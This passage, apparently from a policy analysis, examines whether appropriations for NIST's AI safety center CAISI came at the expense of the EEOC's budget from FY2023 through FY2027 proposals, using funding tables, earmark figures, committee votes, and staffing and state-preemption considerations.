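| 2023 | $1,694.3 million | | None | $455.0 million |
| 2024 | $1,460.0 million | About $857 million | Up to $10 million | $455.0 million |
| 2025 | $1,156.9 million | $857.2 million | $10 million | $455.0 million |
| 2026 | $1,847.1 million | $843.9 million | Up to $10 million | $435.4 million |
| 2027, president's request | $853.9 million | $729.2 million | $27 million | $455.5 million |
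| 2027, House bill | $1,299.8 million | $725.4 million | No sum in the bill's NIST section | $379.5 million |

The totals through FY2026 come from the Congressional Research Service and include supplemental appropriations, which Congress passes outside the regular bills. Earmarks fund projects that members of Congress pick for particular recipients, such as a university in their state. The money passes through NIST's budget, but NIST's laboratories can't use it for their own work. *FY2027 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2026), a budget tracker from the American Institute of Physics, notes that Congress has included a large amount of earmarks in recent years. The tracker's charts generally exclude them.

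In FY2024, Congress created the institute's allocation while cutting NIST's total funding by $234.3 million, or 14%, based on the figures in the table. Accounts that put the cut at nearly 12% use a different baseline. The EEOC kept its $455 million, while many others in the bill lost funding, including the National Science Foundation (8%) and the Justice Department (3%).

If the institute's money had come from the EEOC, the EEOC's budget should have fallen that year. It is impossible to rule out that the EEOC would otherwise have received an increase, but the institute's whole allocation would have added at most $10 million, or 2.2%, to the EEOC's budget.

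Other research at NIST is more likely to have lost money to the institute, unless Congress raised the laboratories' account to cover the added expense. The size of NIST's overall cut doesn't show whether Congress did so, because earmarks and construction make the total vary widely.

The full-year continuing resolution for FY2025 carried no earmarks and held most other funding level. NIST's total dropped by $303.1 million, so about that much of its FY2024 money had probably gone to earmarks. The institute's ceiling of $10 million was 1.2% of the roughly $857 million the laboratories had. It could have displaced up to $10 million of other research, and less if NIST counted work it was already doing toward the institute's share.

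In FY2025, funding for the EEOC and the institute stayed level while NIST's total fell by a fifth. If money simply moved between NIST and the EEOC, the EEOC's funding should have risen in FY2024 or FY2025, but it rose in neither year.

FY2026 is the only year that looks like a trade, because the EEOC lost $19.6 million while NIST gained $690.2 million. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* puts the increase in NIST's research account alone at $392 million.

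Almost all of NIST's increase came from earmarks. They made up about $405 million of the research account, and without them the laboratories had $13.3 million less than in FY2025. The construction account totaled $385.9 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee lists $128 million of that for NIST's own buildings, $40 million more than the year before, and the remaining $258 million appears to be earmarks too. Together, the two sets of earmarks come to about $663 million, or 96% of NIST's increase.

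The EEOC's cut therefore coincided with a large rise in earmarks for members' projects, some extra money for NIST's buildings and a small cut to NIST's laboratories. CAISI received no increase that the EEOC's cut could have funded. The earmarks in NIST's budget were 34 times the size of the EEOC's cut, so they are a far more plausible competitor for the EEOC's money than CAISI.

Even the earmarks may have had nothing to do with the EEOC's cut. Congress gave the EEOC $435.4 million, exactly what the administration had requested. In the same budget, the administration also proposed cutting NIST's research account.

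### How much CAISI could cost the EEOC

Under a spending ceiling, agencies in the same bill compete for money in principle, but how much they compete depends on what Congress would otherwise do with the money. If Congress closed CAISI and gave all $10 million to the EEOC, that would restore about half of what the EEOC lost in FY2026. This is the largest effect the current allocation could have, and it assumes that no other agency in the bill would get any of the money.

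If Congress divided the $10 million among all recipients in the CJS bill in proportion to their FY2026 funding, the EEOC would get roughly $53,000, because it receives about 0.5% of the bill's $82.6 billion. Appropriators don't divide money this way, but the example shows how little one small item in a very large bill can affect another.

The competition would matter more if CAISI grew. Raising its allocation to the $100 million a year that Representative Jay Obernolte proposed and withdrew would take another $90 million, which is about a fifth of the EEOC's FY2026 budget but little more than 0.1% of the bill. The subcommittee could find the money in many places, but the EEOC and other small agencies would have more reason to worry that it would come from their budgets.

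### Proposals for FY2027

The president's FY2027 request would increase funding for both CAISI, which would receive $27 million, and the EEOC, which would gain $20.1 million. NIST's research funding would fall by $114.7 million from its FY2026 level, excluding earmarks, so the money for CAISI would come at the expense of NIST's other laboratory work rather than the EEOC.

House Republicans instead proposed $379.5 million for the EEOC, a 12.8% cut, when the agency's staffing was already at a historic low, according to Bloomberg Law's *House Republicans Propose $55 Million Funding Cut for EEOC* (2026). The proposal is $76 million below the president's request and is the same amount the EEOC received in FY2018 and FY2019, before several years of inflation.

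The same bill would cut NIST. The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026) provides $1 billion for NIST's research account but reserves $274.6 million for earmarks, leaving $725.4 million, 14% less than in FY2026. House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* puts the reduction in NIST's research programs at $119 million. The House bill would cut the EEOC and NIST's laboratories by similar percentages, which counts against the idea that one is paying for the other.

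The bill's NIST section does not set a sum for CAISI. Congress would normally put that figure in the accompanying documents, as in earlier years. For the House bill, that document is House Report 119-652, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026). Even if the report provided a large increase for CAISI, the money would come out of NIST's reduced research account.

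Other agencies in the bill would gain far more than CAISI could. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would give the Justice Department an extra $1.56 billion, including increases for the FBI and for housing federal prisoners. Members' projects across the bill would cost $1.075 billion, about 19 times the EEOC's proposed cut.

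The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, including those on advanced AI chips, would get another $215 million. That is nearly four times the amount the EEOC would lose. The bureau is a much better example than CAISI of money going to AI and national security under the same ceiling as the EEOC. But the president requested the same $450 million for the bureau while asking for more for the EEOC, so increasing the bureau's funding did not require cutting the EEOC's.

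The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bill much later, on November 12, 2026, marked as a draft for a committee vote. It would provide a total of $81.1 billion. House Republicans put their own bill at $77.3 billion, while House Democrats put the same bill at $80 billion, so the Senate bill is larger by about $1 billion to nearly $4 billion, depending on which House figure is used.

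A larger bill gives negotiators more room to avoid cutting the EEOC. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary of the draft by Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but gives no figure for the EEOC or CAISI. NIST had about $1.18 billion in FY2026 without earmarks and $1.85 billion with them. The Senate figure would be a small cut if it excludes earmarks, but a very large one if it includes them.

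Congress had not enacted any of these proposals by early December. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, published on November 19, described funding levels as unsettled and still under negotiation before the temporary law expired on December 11. The foundation found that the Senate's figures for most civilian research accounts were close to FY2026 levels. If the final bill follows the Senate on research and the House on the EEOC, NIST would do better than the EEOC, but that would not show that CAISI was the reason.

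### What would show a transfer

When Congress moves money from one account to another, it usually leaves a clear record. Under H.R. 8845, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration would receive $659.2 million from a fund for promoting American fishery products. The Patent and Trademark Office would have to transfer $2.45 million to the Commerce Department's inspector general. NIST could transfer up to $9 million to a fund that pays for services shared within the department. The bill's NIST section includes no transfer from the EEOC.

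Members who want to add money to an appropriations bill on the House floor usually pair the increase with an offsetting cut elsewhere in the bill. An amendment that raised NIST's account by $10 million and lowered the EEOC's by the same amount would be direct evidence of a trade, even if it failed.

The committee's recorded votes on the FY2027 bill contain nothing like this. The House Appropriations Committee's *Full Committee Votes* (2026) lists 21 votes from May 13, 2026. Four were on proposals to provide or set aside specific sums:

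- at least $30 million for the Justice Department section that prosecutes public corruption
- $4.32 billion in emergency money for economic development after disasters
- $200 million for preventing community violence
- $285.5 million for trade promotion and economic development

All four failed, and none involved NIST or the EEOC. Five other motions would have struck sections of the bill that the list identifies only by number. The list also leaves out voice votes, so it is not a complete record of what members proposed.

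Congress could also identify the source of the money in an explanatory statement. In the FY2026 statement, it identified NIST's own AI money as the source for CAISI.

No known amendment, instruction or offset moved money from the EEOC to the institute. This is strong evidence against a deliberate transfer but weaker evidence against competition for funds. The subcommittee's leaders and staff settle many trade-offs before they publish a bill, and they don't have to explain why one agency's figure is lower than it might have been. The Senate Appropriations Committee acknowledges that it had to balance "competing priorities" with limited resources, but it names broad purposes such as law enforcement and scientific research, rather than a choice between NIST and the EEOC.

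### Policy decisions and general cuts

Decisions by the agencies' own leaders explain the decline in AI enforcement better than competition with CAISI for money does. The EEOC stopped pursuing disparate impact during FY2025, when its budget was still $455 million, the same as the year before. Congress did not cut that budget until January 2026. The CFPB's acting director tried to stop requesting money that the law allowed him to request. The FTC's chairman wanted a smaller staff and asked for a smaller budget.

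Closing CAISI would not have changed any of these decisions. More money might not reverse them either, since the president's FY2027 request would restore the EEOC's funding but not its disparate-impact work.

House Democrats tried to change the EEOC's policies in the May 2026 committee session. Bonnie Watson Coleman of New Jersey proposed directing the agency to take certain actions on disparate impact, which the committee rejected 31 to 26. Lauren Underwood of Illinois proposed barring the EEOC from using its funds to rescind or revise its data collection rules, which include the EEO-1 report. The committee rejected that 33 to 28, about two months before the EEOC voted to scrap the report. Neither proposal would have cost the EEOC or NIST any money. Members who wanted stronger enforcement were fighting over how the agency used its budget as well as how large that budget was.

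General budget cuts also explain some of the losses. House Republicans say their FY2027 bill supports the administration's effort to "right-size the bureaucracy" by reducing salaries and expenses where appropriate. An agency like the EEOC is an obvious target because it spends most of its budget on staff.

But the cuts have been selective. In FY2026, total regular funding for the CJS bill rose by 0.2%, while the EEOC's fell by 4%. The House proposal for FY2027 would cut the EEOC and other bodies working on civil rights or legal aid. The Commission on Civil Rights would lose 18% of its funding, and the Legal Services Corporation, which funds lawyers for people with low incomes, would lose half. The bill would also eliminate the Justice Department's Community Relations Service, which mediates local conflicts. Federal law enforcement and the US trade representative would get more money. This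 pattern suggests a deliberate choice about which work to support, with cuts to both science and civil rights.

The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the fourth signer of the 2023 joint statement, also fits this explanation. Its money comes from the General Legal Activities account, which also funds several other groups of government lawyers. Congress cut the account from $1.09 billion in FY2025 to $900 million in FY2026, and the House would raise it to $1.015 billion in FY2027. These figures don't show the division's share. House Republicans do name one part of the division they support, a new gun rights section. A larger budget for the division would not necessarily mean more work on discriminatory software.

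The shared ceiling could still have made a subcommittee that wanted to protect NIST's AI work a little less willing to spare the EEOC from cuts. But that effect would have been small compared with the influence of the administration's requests and the majority party's preferences, both of which are on record.

### Competition for technical staff

Government agencies also compete for people. The AI Safety Institute needed engineers who understood machine learning, and in 2024 the FTC and the CFPB wanted technologists too. Few people with these skills will work for a government salary, so even a small institute could make recruitment harder for the other agencies.

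Competition for technical staff is more direct than any competition in the appropriations bills, but later events have weakened the argument for it. The FTC dismissed some of its technology staff in early 2025, and the CFPB lost most of its technologists around the same time. Those agencies were giving up people they already had, some of whom CAISI could in principle have hired, rather than failing to fill jobs because NIST had hired the candidates.

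The jobs also overlap only partly. A machine-learning engineer could do useful work at CAISI or at an enforcement agency, but an expert in employment tests is unlikely to leave the EEOC for CAISI.

AI companies are a stronger competitor for the engineers because they can pay far more than any agency. If Congress responded by giving only CAISI more freedom in hiring or pay, the center's advantage over the enforcement agencies could grow. Giving the enforcement agencies the same freedom would avoid this.

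### Competition for Congress's time

Members of Congress have limited time for AI, so a hearing on catastrophic risk can take the place of one on biased hiring software. Floor debates and the efforts of party leaders, who decide which bills get a vote, involve the same tradeoff.

The House Science Committee oversees NIST but not the EEOC, the FTC or the CFPB, so the time it spends on CAISI is not taken from supervising those agencies. The committee can, however, add to the demands on NIST's budget. It approved two amendments to its CAISI bill that would have the center study AI systems that do AI research and add research on explaining how models work, without raising the authorized sum.

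The House Appropriations Committee is a better place to look for a conflict, because the same members fund both NIST and the EEOC. At its May 2026 session, two of the 21 recorded votes were specifically about the EEOC's enforcement work, and none was described as being about CAISI. By that measure, the EEOC received more of the committee's time, although the members who wanted stronger enforcement lost both votes.

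House Democrats' summary of the bill gives some evidence for the other side. It opens with three main criticisms, including the bill's cuts to scientific research at NIST and other agencies. The EEOC's cut appears only in the list of funding levels further down. This could mean that science is easier to defend in public, but the complaint is about research in general and doesn't mention AI safety. The summary objects to cuts at both NIST and the EEOC, so their defenders in Congress are often the same people.

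### Bills that combine CAISI with limits on state laws

The most serious conflict may come from legislation that would take no money from the enforcement agencies. The discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan would give CAISI a legal basis and ban many state AI laws. If supporters of CAISI accepted the ban to get the rest of the bill, people harmed by AI could lose legal protection.

State law matters more now that the EEOC and the CFPB have given up disparate-impact enforcement. Some states have adopted protections, such as Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. A federal ban on such state laws could remove some of these protections without restoring federal enforcement.

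The two issues may be separable. Many state AI laws have opponents who would want a federal ban even if CAISI didn't exist, so the center may be part of the bargain without being its cause. A ban can also cover state laws on catastrophic risk, which gives people worried about that risk their own reason to oppose it.

Congress can also support CAISI without the ban by passing H.R. 9363. The House Science Committee members who voted for that bill did not have to choose between testing advanced models and keeping state protections. They would have to if congressional leaders put CAISI into a larger package, and the outcome would depend on which state laws the final text covered.
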